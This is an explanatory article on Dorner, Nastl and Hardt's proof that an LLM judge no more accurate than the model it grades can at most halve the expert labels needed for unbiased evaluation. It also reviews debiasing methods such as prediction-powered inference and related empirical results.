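# Dorner, Nastl and Hardt on the limits of using AI judges to evaluate stronger AI models

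## AI judges and the hope of correcting them with a few expert labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt study the use of existing language models to grade new ones. Their main result is a proof that when the grading model is no more accurate than the model under test, using its verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a sound evaluation by at most half, whatever statistical correction one applies. They posted the paper in October 2024 and last revised it in January 2026. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt is a director and Nastl a doctoral researcher, announced in *Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl, Moritz Hardt* (2025) that the paper had been selected for an oral presentation at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

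### Why evaluators want a substitute for experts

Evaluating a language model means estimating how often its outputs meet some trusted standard. Sometimes a program can apply the standard, for example when a multiple-choice test has an answer key. Open-ended questions usually have no key, so someone who knows the subject must read each output and give a verdict, called an expert label. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) remark in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that this can become quite costly beyond a few hundred labels. But evaluators often need more than that. If two models both succeed about 80% of the time and their true success rates differ by two percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 3,000 labels per model before the gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. Each new model also needs new labels, because a verdict on one answer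 doesn't help grade a different one.

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates model outputs in place of an expert. In question answering, it marks an answer as acceptable or not. In a head-to-head comparison, it picks the better of two models' replies to the same prompt. In safety testing, it decides whether a tester's attempt to make a model produce harmful material succeeded.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, did much to establish the use of AI judges. They gathered about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' replies to 80 open-ended questions, along with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But evaluations are meant to measure an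 average, and a judge that usually agrees with humans on single outputs can still get the average wrong. High agreement therefore isn't enough to show that a nearly free AI judge can replace the experts.

### True scores and judge scores

Dorner and colleagues put all these uses into one format. Every output of the evaluated model has a true score s, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and which only an expert label reveals. In a head-to-head comparison, a success is a reply that the experts prefer to the rival's. The average true score, b, is the number the evaluator wants. The judge score is the judge's own 1 or 0 for the same output. Two rates describe how the two scores relate:

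- p, the true positive rate, is the share of successes that the judge scores 1.
- q, the true negative rate, is the share of failures that the judge scores 0.

The agreement rate, the share of all outputs on which the scores match, is then bp + (1 − b)q. The judge bias is the average judge score minus b, which equals (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p). The first term is the share of outputs that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share that it wrongly fails. These two shares add up to the disagreement rate.

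If a model succeeds on 80% of its outputs, and a judge passes 95% of the correct ones (p = 0.95) and fails 60% of the wrong ones (q = 0.6), the judge wrongly fails 4% of all outputs and wrongly passes 8%. Its agreement with the true labels is 88%, but its average score is 84%, which overstates the model's success rate by four points. Such a gap between p and q is quite ordinary. Fisch and colleagues point out that a judge can often confirm a correct answer from a source such as Wikipedia, whereas a search may find nothing that confirms or refutes a wrong one.

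The rates p and q depend on both the judge and the model being evaluated, so an evaluator cannot measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from every model's score.

### How raw judge scores mislead

Some causes of bias in AI judges are already known. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and it was the most consistent of the three judges they tried. When they padded answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. They also saw signs that some judges favour their own replies, but had too little data to be sure.

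Dorner and colleagues test how such errors affect a ranking. They use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, whose answer key makes the true ranking easy to compute. The judge answers each question without seeing the key, and the evaluated model gets a judge score of 1 if its answer matches the judge's. In one trial, GPT-4, which got 84% of MMLU right, judged Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious, improved versions of it. In the other, Llama-3 70B, which got 79% right, judged the ten models that led the public HELM leaderboard in July 2024. Both judges ranked the models incorrectly. The second trial is better evidence that the problem arises among real models, in this case those of 2024, because the first included fictitious ones.

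The paper's first proposition explains how an AI judge can exactly reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a task has two possible answers and each new model is strictly better than the judge, meaning it is right wherever the judge is right and on some further questions too. The judge and the model agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. They disagree only where the model is right and the judge is wrong. The average judge score, which measures this agreement, is therefore the judge's own accuracy plus the new model's error rate. With a judge that is 80% accurate, models with true scores of 85%, 90% and 95% receive 95%, 90% and 85%. A perfect model would get 80%, and an exact copy of the judge would get 100%.

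Real models are seldom strictly better in this sense, and most tasks allow more than one wrong answer, so the proposition describes an extreme case. The ranking reverses because the judge makes the same mistakes as the weaker models. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge on MMLU that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, the ranking barely changed. Low agreement can be harmless when mistakes are random, because they shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, at least with enough questions.

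High agreement is only a weak guarantee against bias. The second proposition states that a judge with agreement rate r can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction. The expressions above show that the bias reaches 1 − r upward if all the disagreements are wrong passes, and downward if they are all wrong fails. (The upward extreme requires r to be at least b, since a judge that never fails a success already agrees on all of the successes.) Suppose the agreement rate is 85% and two models have true scores of 55% and 84%. If the judge errs only in favour of the first model and only against the second, their average judge scores are 70% and 69%, and the much worse model comes out ahead. At 85% agreement, each score can be off by 15 points, so only gaps above 30 points are safe from reversal. This is a worst case, and typical errors will do less damage, but an evaluator who knows only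 the agreement rate cannot rule it out.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that evaluators still commonly report raw judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval. In a case study on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true accuracies differed by 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

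### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

One response is to remove known biases one at a time. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and correct every bias. The alternative is to measure the overall bias without identifying its causes. Experts label a small random sample of the outputs, and researchers measure how far the judge's average is off on that sample and adjust for it. A debiasing method is an estimator that combines many judge scores with a few expert labels in this way and is right on average.

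The idea is older than LLM judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied it to metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text. They used control variates, a standard technique that reduces the noise in one average by using a related quantity whose average is known more precisely. They showed that the number of human judgments saved depends on how strongly the metric correlates with human verdicts on individual outputs and on how much the annotators disagree. Even with perfectly consistent annotators, halving the number of judgments requires a correlation of at least 0.71. For one question-answering system they tested, the correlation with ROUGE was 0.31.

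Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned the idea into a general framework for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and a great many machine predictions. Their estimator for an average, which they trace to the "difference estimator" of survey statistics, became the standard one for debiasing LLM judges. Let n be the number of outputs with expert labels and N the much larger number with judge scores only. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) computes

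estimate = (average judge score on the N outputs) − (average of judge score minus true score on the n outputs).

Over repeated random samples, the first term averages b plus the judge bias, and the second averages the judge bias, so the bias cancels and leaves b. This holds for any judge, however poor, but it requires the labelled outputs to be a fair sample of the whole pool. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which applies PPI to the evaluation of AI models, warns that the guarantees no longer hold if the sample isn't fair.

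The estimate's precision depends on the quality of the judge. Since N is large, the first term hardly fluctuates, and nearly all the noise comes from the second. The second term is an average of entries that are 0 where judge and expert agree and +1 or −1 where they disagree. If disagreements are rare enough, this average is less noisy than the average of the true scores, so the estimate is more precise than one from the expert labels alone.

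"Rare enough" is a real condition, and plain PPI can fail it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ:

estimate = (average true score on the n outputs) + λ × (average judge score on the N outputs − average judge score on the n outputs).

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The bracketed term averages zero over repeated samples, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. If the judge scores are lower on the labelled outputs than on the pool, the labelled outputs were probably harder than usual, and the estimate should move up. How far it should move depends on how closely the judge scores track the true scores. The best λ is the covariance of the two scores divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge score. In practice one estimates it from the labelled sample, and in large samples the resulting estimate is never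 less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

In the earlier example, the model has a true score of 80% and the judge has p = 0.95 and q = 0.6. An evaluator has 10,000 outputs with judge scores, averaging 84%, and pays for expert labels on 200 more. The experts mark 156 of these 200 as successes, or 78%. The judge passes 148 of the 156 successes and 18 of the 44 failures, for a total of 166, or 83%. The estimated judge bias is therefore 83 − 78 = 5 points, and plain PPI gives 84 − 5 = 79%. The best weight here is about 0.64, so weighted PPI gives 78 + 0.64 × (84 − 83) = 78.6%.

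| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for this precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 78.0% | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 79.0% | 2.5 points | 264 |
| Weighted PPI | 0.64 | 78.6% | 2.3 points | 309 |

The plain estimate happens to be closest to the truth in this sample, but over many samples the weighted one has the smallest error. The plain estimate would need 309 labels to be as accurate as the weighted one is with 200. Dorner and colleagues call this ratio, here about 1.55, the sample efficiency factor, τ.

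When the same judge, with the same p and q, grades a better model whose true score is 95%, the agreement rate rises to 93%, but plain PPI becomes worse than using no judge. With plain PPI, 200 labels give only as much precision as about 139 labels would without the judge. So few outputs are failures that the true scores barely vary, and the judge's errors add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. The best weight drops to about 0.36, and weighted PPI makes the 200 labels equivalent to about 249. Boyeau and colleagues saw the same problem in real data when they evaluated models that predict the effects of protein mutations. Plain PPI did worse than the trusted measurements alone, and weighted PPI did better.

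### What the correction had saved by 2024

Chaganty and colleagues tested their estimator on systems for summarisation and question answering, for which they had collected 10,000 human judgments. It cut the cost of evaluation by only 7 to 13%, which they attributed to both weak metrics and inconsistent annotators. They estimated that a perfect metric would have made each human judgment worth about three, while perfectly consistent annotators with the same metrics would have made it worth only about one and a half. They had also proved that no unbiased estimator could do better in the worst case, so better metrics offered much more hope of further savings than better statistics.

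LLM judges were much better metrics, and the savings grew. In the 2025 version of their paper, Boyeau and colleagues used 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena on 20 language models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Weighted PPI increased the effective sample size of the human votes by 20 to 25%, and by 20 to 35% with other judges. The gain reached about 50% on the protein task and on image classification, although there a specialised model or the classifier's own confidence stood in for the expert. Dorner and colleagues reviewed applications of PPI to model evaluation up to October 2024 and found that gains in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and always stayed below 100%. A 50% gain saves a third of the labels, and a 100% gain saves half. Boyeau and colleagues had also found that better judges brought larger gains, so it was natural to expect the gains to keep rising as judges improved.

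## The proof that a weaker judge saves at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues show that the savings depend only on the squared correlation between judge scores and true scores. They also show that this squared correlation is at most one half when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

### From correlation to labels saved

The sample efficiency factor τ is a ratio of variances:

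τ = (variance of the estimate from expert labels alone) / (variance of the estimate that also uses the judge).

The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of labels, so an estimate with half the variance is worth twice as many labels. With expert labels alone the variance is b(1 − b)/n. Weighted PPI, which adjusts the experts' average using the judge scores, multiplies this by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N). Here ρ² is the squared correlation, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation in true scores the judge scores account for. Writing m for the average judge score,

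ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (m(1 − m)).

It follows that τ = 1/(1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)). As N grows, n/N shrinks towards zero and τ rises towards its ceiling, 1/(1 − ρ²). The judge therefore saves at most a fraction ρ² of the expert labels. With a squared correlation of 0.25, it saves at most a quarter of them, and saving nine in ten would require a squared correlation of at least 0.9.

In the earlier example of a model with a true score of 80% and a judge with p = 0.95 and q = 0.6, ρ² is 0.36. With 10,000 judge scores, 200 expert labels were worth 309. Unlimited judge scores would raise that only to 313.

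More judge scores help so little because they only show what share of outputs the judge passes and what share it fails. In this example the judge passes 84% and fails 16%, and with enough scores the evaluator can estimate these shares as precisely as they like. But the evaluator also needs to know how many outputs in each group are successes (here about 90% of those passed and 25% of those failed), which only expert labels can show. The variation within the two groups is 1 − ρ² of the original variation, or 64%, and the evaluator has to average it out using expert labels.

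### No other unbiased estimator does better

Theorem 5 of the paper extends the ceiling from weighted PPI to every unbiased estimator that uses n outputs with both scores and N further outputs with judge scores only. The variance of any such estimator is at least that of PPI with the best weight λ, so none can exceed the ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²). The theorem is stronger than the worst-case result of Chaganty and colleagues because it holds for every combination of b, p and q.

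The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on the precision of unbiased estimators. Data allow a precise estimate of an unknown number only if changing that number would noticeably change how probable the data are. The unknowns here are b, p and q. A three-by-three matrix called the Fisher information records how sensitive the data are to each of them, and how far a change in one can mimic a change in another. An output without an expert label adds information only about the average judge score m, and many combinations of b, p and q give the same m. Inverting the matrix gives the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of b can have when p and q are also unknown. Dorner and colleagues did the algebra with a computer algebra system and found that this minimum equals the variance of PPI with the best weight.

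Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, reach the same conclusion by a different method, semiparametric efficiency theory, which gives the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. With binary scores, optimally weighted PPI achieves this minimum, as does maximum likelihood, which picks the values of b, p and q that make the data most probable. Plain PPI generally has a larger variance, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from medical testing that estimates p and q and then solves for b, has a larger one still. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and equal error rates on successes and failures, weighted PPI typically gave confidence intervals 35 to 55% narrower than plain PPI did.

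Estimating the best λ from the labelled sample can make the final estimate slightly biased. Strictly speaking, Theorem 5 does not cover such estimators, but this second derivation, a large-sample result, does.

Theorem 5 rests on four assumptions:

- Both the true score and the judge score are binary.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample, chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts. The statement of the theorem that Dorner and colleagues published in 2025 left this partly implicit, and their 2026 revision spells it out.
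- The estimator works from the scores alone. It has no model of which prompts are hard for the evaluated model or for the judge.
- The estimator is right on average whatever the values of b, p and q.

The proof depends on the last assumption. Someone who already knew that p = 0.95 and q = 0.6 could calculate the model's true score from the average judge score of 84%, as (0.84 − 0.4)/(0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.8, and would need no expert labels. For a new model, though, the evaluator has to learn p and q from labels.

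### The limit of one half

Theorem 6 states that if the agreement rate is at least 0.5 and at most b, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Corollary 7 combines this with Theorem 5 to show that, under the same condition, τ is at most 2 for every unbiased estimator of the kind described above.

The condition is meant to capture the evaluation frontier, where the new model may be better than every available judge. It compares the model's accuracy on its task (b) with the judge's accuracy at grading (the agreement rate), which makes sense when the two tasks are about equally hard. The agreement rate equals the judge's own accuracy on questions with two possible answers, but it can be higher on questions with more, because a judge that picks one wrong answer will still correctly reject a different wrong answer from the model. Suppose a judge gets 84% of four-option questions right, a model gets 85%, and they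 give different wrong answers on 3% of the questions. The agreement rate is then 87%, which is above the model's score, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper's short summary says the limit holds when the judge is "no more accurate than the evaluated model", which is therefore exact only for two-answer tasks.

A judge that meets the condition agrees with the experts no more often than a rule that passes every output unread. That rule's agreement rate is b, since it is right about every success and wrong about every failure. The lower limit of 0.5 excludes judges that are mostly wrong, because reversing the verdicts of a judge that was always wrong would give the correct label every time.

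To prove Theorem 6, Dorner and colleagues maximise ρ² with b and the agreement rate a held fixed. This fixes the total number of judge errors, but not how they divide between wrong passes and wrong failures. The true negative rate q determines that division, because p must equal (a − (1 − b)q)/b. They differentiate ρ² with respect to q and find two points where the slope is zero. At one of them ρ² is 0, so it is a minimum. The other is at a negative q, which is impossible. The maximum must therefore be at one end of the range, q = 0 or q = 1.

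With q = 0, the judge passes every failure, and the outputs it fails are all successes. The formula becomes

ρ² = (b − a)(1 − b) / (b(1 − b + a)),

which never exceeds 1/9. It reaches that value when the agreement rate is 50% and the model's true score is 75%.

With q = 1, the judge never passes a failure, and all its errors are successes that it wrongly fails. Then

ρ² = (1 − b)(a + b − 1) / (b(2 − a − b)).

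For a given b, this increases with the agreement rate, so under the theorem's condition it is largest when a = b. Its value is then 1 − 1/(2b), which approaches one half as b approaches 1.

If a model has a true score of 90% and a judge has an agreement rate of 90%, the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. In the best case, the judge passes 800 of these and none of the wrong ones, so it makes 100 errors, as many as the model. Expert labels on the passed answers would add no information, since all of them are right. The 200 failed answers are half right and half wrong, and the judge's verdict doesn't help tell them apart. The squared correlation is 0.444 and τ is 1.8, so an evaluator who would otherwise need 900 expert labels needs 500.

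The factor of two arises for the same reason. A judge that makes as many errors as the model can at best narrow the search for failures to twice as many answers as there are failures, so half of those answers will be successes.

It also shows that two is slightly generous. An intermediate step in the paper's appendix gives the sharper limit τ ≤ 2b. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, a judge that meets the condition can multiply the value of the labels by at most 1.2, and for one that succeeds 75% of the time by at most 1.5. Only as scores near 100% does the limit approach 2. (If the judge makes fewer errors than the model, the condition fails and the limit is higher.)

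### Why a high agreement rate guarantees nothing

The best case requires all of the judge's errors to be in the same direction. Each judge in this table grades the same 1,000 answers, 900 of which are right, and agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

| Right answers passed (of 900) | Wrong answers passed (of 100) | Balanced agreement | ρ² | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 94% | 0.44 | 1.80 |
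| 850 | 50 | 72% | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 890 | 90 | 54% | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The judge in the middle row has no bias, since its 50 wrong passes cancel its 50 wrong failures, yet it saves only about a fifth of the labels. The paper's Proposition 8 shows that for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, some combination of model and judge has zero judge bias and zero correlation. Suppose a judge passes 94.7% of answers at random, and the model it grades has a true score of 94.7%. Both scores are 1 on 89.7% of answers and 0 on another 0.3%, so the agreement rate is 90%. The average judge score equals the model's true score, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so τ is 1.

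The judge's average is correct for this model, but the evaluator doesn't know that and so can't rely on it. The same judge would give 94.7% to a model that succeeds half the time. Checking the average for this model takes as many expert labels as measuring the model's score directly.

Dorner and colleagues propose a better indicator, balanced agreement, which is the average of p and q. It gives successes and failures equal weight however rare the failures are. The random judge has a balanced agreement of 50%, the same as a coin toss. Writing B for balanced agreement, Theorem 12 states that

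4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2B − 1|.

For the judge in the middle row of the table, this places ρ² between 0.07 and 0.44, a wide range. Unlike the agreement rate, though, balanced agreement guarantees some savings whenever it differs from 50%. The guarantee weakens for very good models, because the factor 4b(1 − b) is 0.36 at a true score of 90% and only 0.04 at 99%. In the MMLU data the paper examines, the actual savings were much closer to the lower limit than the upper.

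The upper limit implies that ρ² cannot exceed the smaller of p and q if balanced agreement is at least 50%. A judge that catches only 30% of a model's failures will therefore save at most 30% of the labels, even if it never marks a correct answer wrong. This matters in practice for frontier models because a weaker judge is likely to miss their failures.

The extreme case is the earlier one with two-answer questions and strictly better models, where raw judge scores exactly reverse the ranking. The judge marks every wrong answer as correct, so q = 0. At that value ρ² is at most 1/9, so Proposition 11 limits τ to 1.125. Reaching even that limit requires a judge barely better than chance. A judge that is 80% accurate can achieve at most about 1.01 against any strictly better model. Debiasing would still correct the ranking, but it would need almost as many expert labels as an evaluation without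 the judge.

### Judges that give graded scores

A judge can give a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability it assigns to the evaluated model's answer. This score may carry more information than a pass-or-fail verdict, but Dorner and colleagues show that a similar limit applies.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt first recalibrate the judge by replacing each score with the actual success rate among outputs that have that score. They then define soft agreement as the average, over all outputs, of r for each success and 1 − r for each failure, where r is the recalibrated score. In the 90% example, the 800 answers the judge passed have a recalibrated score of 1 and the 200 it failed have a score of 0.5, so the soft agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Proposition 9 shows that this generalises the binary case, because any binary judge that meets the condition of Theorem 6 also has a soft agreement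 between 0.5 and b after recalibration. By Theorem 10, if the recalibrated soft agreement is at most b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and τ is at most 2 for PPI.

This proof is shorter than the binary one. Outputs with a recalibrated score of r succeed with probability r, so the variance that remains among them is r(1 − r). Their soft agreement is r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r(1 − r), so the remaining variance, averaged over all outputs, is half of the soft disagreement. If the soft disagreement is at least 1 − b, the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing this by the total variance of the true scores, b(1 − b), gives a ratio of at least 1/(2b), so τ ≤ 2b again. Recalibration never lowers the squared correlation, so the limit also holds for the judge's original scores.

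Theorem 10 is weaker than Corollary 7 in one respect, because it covers only PPI rather than every unbiased estimator. Three numbers describe the joint distribution of two binary scores, but graded scores can follow any distribution, and Dorner and colleagues found a general version of Theorem 5 too hard to prove. The difference could matter, because Chen and colleagues show that weighted PPI is not always the most precise method for graded scores. It works best when the success rate rises in a straight line with the judge's score and loses precision when the relationship is curved. The efficient estimator recalibrates the scores first, but the bound of Dorner and colleagues also holds for recalibrated scores. Together, the two results imply that no well-behaved estimator can use graded scores to exceed the factor of two in large random samples under the same condition. Neither paper draws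 this conclusion explicitly.

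## What tests on real models and judges have shown

Dorner and colleagues compared their limit with data from three public benchmarks. For each judge and evaluated model, they took outputs that already had both a true score and a judge score. They computed the squared correlation between the two scores, ρ², and converted it to the best possible sample efficiency factor, 1/(1 − ρ²). They did not rerun any evaluation with fewer expert labels. Their values assume unlimited judge scores and the ideal weight λ, so a real evaluation would do slightly worse.

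Theorem 6 follows from algebra, so τ cannot exceed 2 in any data that meet its condition. The experiments can show how far below 2 τ falls with real judges, and whether it stays below 2 when the judge is better than the theorem assumes.

### The benchmarks of 2024

For MMLU, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used answers from the ten leading HELM models in their ranking trial and some others. They pooled all 57 subjects into one test and again used the judge's own answers as the key. τ stayed below 2, often well below, except when the flagship models of the time judged Llama-2 7B, a far weaker model. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B.

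A short calculation shows why τ can stay below 2 even when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. The theorem's best case requires the judge to err only by marking correct answers wrong, but real judges also mark wrong answers correct. If the two kinds of error cancel, τ reaches 2 only when the judge's disagreement rate with the answer key falls to about 0.59 × b(1 − b), where b is the model's accuracy. Such a judge must agree with the key on 85% of answers for a model that is right half the time, 90% for one that is right 79% of the time, as Llama-3 70B is, and 97% for one that is right 95% of the time. Llama-2 7B answers a little under half of MMLU correctly, and GPT-4's agreement rate on four-option questions is even higher than its 84% accuracy, so it is unsurprising that τ passed 2 there.

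The second benchmark was MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions from Zheng and colleagues, with replies from six models. Each test item was a pair of replies to the same prompt. The true score was the experts' majority verdict, and the judge score was GPT-4's verdict. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used only the first reply in each conversation and dropped every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 called a tie. τ stayed below 2 for every model, though it came close for some.

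Without ties, every comparison has one winner and one loser, so models win half of their comparisons on average. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, well above most models' win rates, so the theorem doesn't cover most of these cases. The calculation above does cover them, and it gives a τ of 1.96 for an unbiased judge with 85% agreement and a model that wins half the time. Dropping the ties probably raised GPT-4's agreement rate, since it removed many of the closest comparisons.

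The three leading models on the HELM leaderboard served as judges on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. τ was always below 2, even when the strongest judge, Palmyra-X, evaluated the weakest model, Llama-2 7B. The leaderboard lacked newer models such as GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence about better judges.

### Graded scores and single subjects

A judge that must name one answer doesn't show how confident it is. To measure the effect of losing this information, Dorner and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 405B on MMLU and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers A, B, C and D. They rescaled these to sum to 1 and used the probability of the evaluated model's answer as the judge score.

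The graded scores raised τ for every model, but it stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. For Llama-3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, τ slightly exceeded 2, though it had not with pass-or-fail scores. Graded scores therefore don't raise τ above 2 for models stronger than the judge, but they reduce how much more accurate than the model a judge must be for τ to exceed 2.

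A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, and an evaluator who samples each subject separately could benefit from that. GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama-3.1 405B, in each of the 57 MMLU subjects. In most subjects τ was higher than on the pooled test, but it never exceeded 2. When Claude judged GPT-4, τ exceeded 2 in six subjects, and when Llama-3.1 405B judged GPT-4, it did so in one. MMLU's smaller subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance may account for some of these seven cases.

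### Newer judges and human votes

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to find out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. Their correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, relies on estimates of p and q.

Lee and colleagues' condition for beating the human labels is equivalent to the factor of two, though they write it in terms of b, p and q and don't mention τ. Judge scores vary partly because some outputs succeed and others fail, and partly because the judge makes errors. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the estimate from labels alone when the first source contributes more variance than the second. The first source's share of the variance is ρ², so the condition is ρ² > 0.5, or equivalently τ > 2. In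 large samples with unlimited judge scores, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the estimate from labels alone, while weighted PPI multiplies it by only 1 − ρ².

They used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate p and q for seven judges, in comparisons between Alpaca-13B, a small model from 2023, and other models. None of the judges met the condition at any win rate. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, was among those that came closer, but its τ was still below 2 even though it is far more capable than Alpaca-13B.

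Part of the explanation is that voters disagree. The true score here is one user's preference, and Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed only about 80% of the time. A judge that matched the votes as often as a second person would have a τ of about 1.6 for a model that wins half of its comparisons. A more capable judge can't remove this disagreement, though it can learn to predict the majority view. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini did meet the condition, so judges of this generation can exceed the factor of two on some tasks.

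Chen and colleagues studied comparisons between stronger models. They took between 414 and 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three match-ups involving Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same replies. They estimated p and q from a random tenth of the votes. They don't report τ, but it can be calculated from p, q and Claude's actual win rates, which were between 45 and 52%.

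| Claude Opus 4 against | Judge | p | q | Highest τ these rates imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

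Each rate is based on only about two dozen votes and could easily be off by ten points, so the table can't show which judge is better. Still, all six values are far below 2. The highest would save about a fifth of the votes, and three would save almost none.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the random split 1,000 times to compare corrections. In three of the six cases, the 90% confidence interval around the raw judge average never contained the true win rate. Weighted PPI's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, nearly the full range from 0 to 100%. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. None of the corrections was visibly better than using only the human votes, and Rogan–Gladen was much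 worse.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. When the share of successes differs between the labelled outputs and the pool, as can happen when an evaluator reuses an old labelled set, PPI becomes biased, but Rogan–Gladen remains valid if p and q are the same in both sets. An evaluator can't assume that they are for a new model.

### Savings in machine translation

The largest set of recent measurements comes from machine translation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition. Each contains 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, translations by 11 to 17 systems, human quality ratings, and scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

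They define a saving ratio for each metric. For every pair of systems, they compute the difference in human ratings between the two translations of each text, and correlate it with the difference in the metric's scores. They then square this correlation and average it over all pairs. The result is the share of human ratings that the metric would save in comparing two systems, given unlimited metric scores. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 2.

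On the five datasets from 2022 and 2023, the best ratios were:

| Translation task | Best metric | Saving ratio | Approximate τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (2022) | MetricX-XL | 0.155 | 1.18 |
| English to Russian (2022) | MetricX-XXL | 0.135 | 1.16 |
| Chinese to English (2022) | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 1.10 |
| English to Chinese (2023) | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 1.23 |
| Japanese to English (2023) | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 1.11 |

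The winners are all specialised neural networks trained on earlier human ratings. GEMBA-MQM, an ordinary LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors, had ratios of only 0.090 on English to Chinese and 0.062 on Japanese to English.

These figures show that specialised metrics, too, can save far less than half of the labels. However, they don't test Theorem 6, which concerns pass-or-fail scores for one model at a time. Human ratings of translations are also inconsistent, which lowers the correlation that any metric can reach.

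Gao and colleagues also ran the reduced-budget test that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt did not. They repeatedly drew smaller samples to find how many human ratings an evaluator needs, with and without each metric, to detect a real difference between two systems 80% of the time. Across the metrics in each dataset, the saving ratio correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the number of ratings actually saved. This supports using squared correlations to judge how useful a metric is, though the exact saving also depends on how far apart the two systems are.

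A metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still save few human ratings. On Japanese to English, GEMBA-MQM's average scores for the 17 systems had a correlation of 0.985 with the human averages, the fourth-highest of 35 metrics, but its saving ratio was only the sixteenth-highest. Averaging over a thousand texts removes most of the random error in a metric's scores, so systems that differ clearly end up in the right order. The saving depends on the scores for individual texts, which still contain that error.

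In these datasets, having people rate both systems on the same texts sometimes helped more than using any metric. On the three 2022 datasets, the variance of the human-only comparison was on average 2.3 to 2.8 times as large when the two systems were rated on different texts. Using the same texts therefore took fewer than half as many ratings to reach the same precision. On the two 2023 datasets, using different texts increased the variance by only 16 to 18%.

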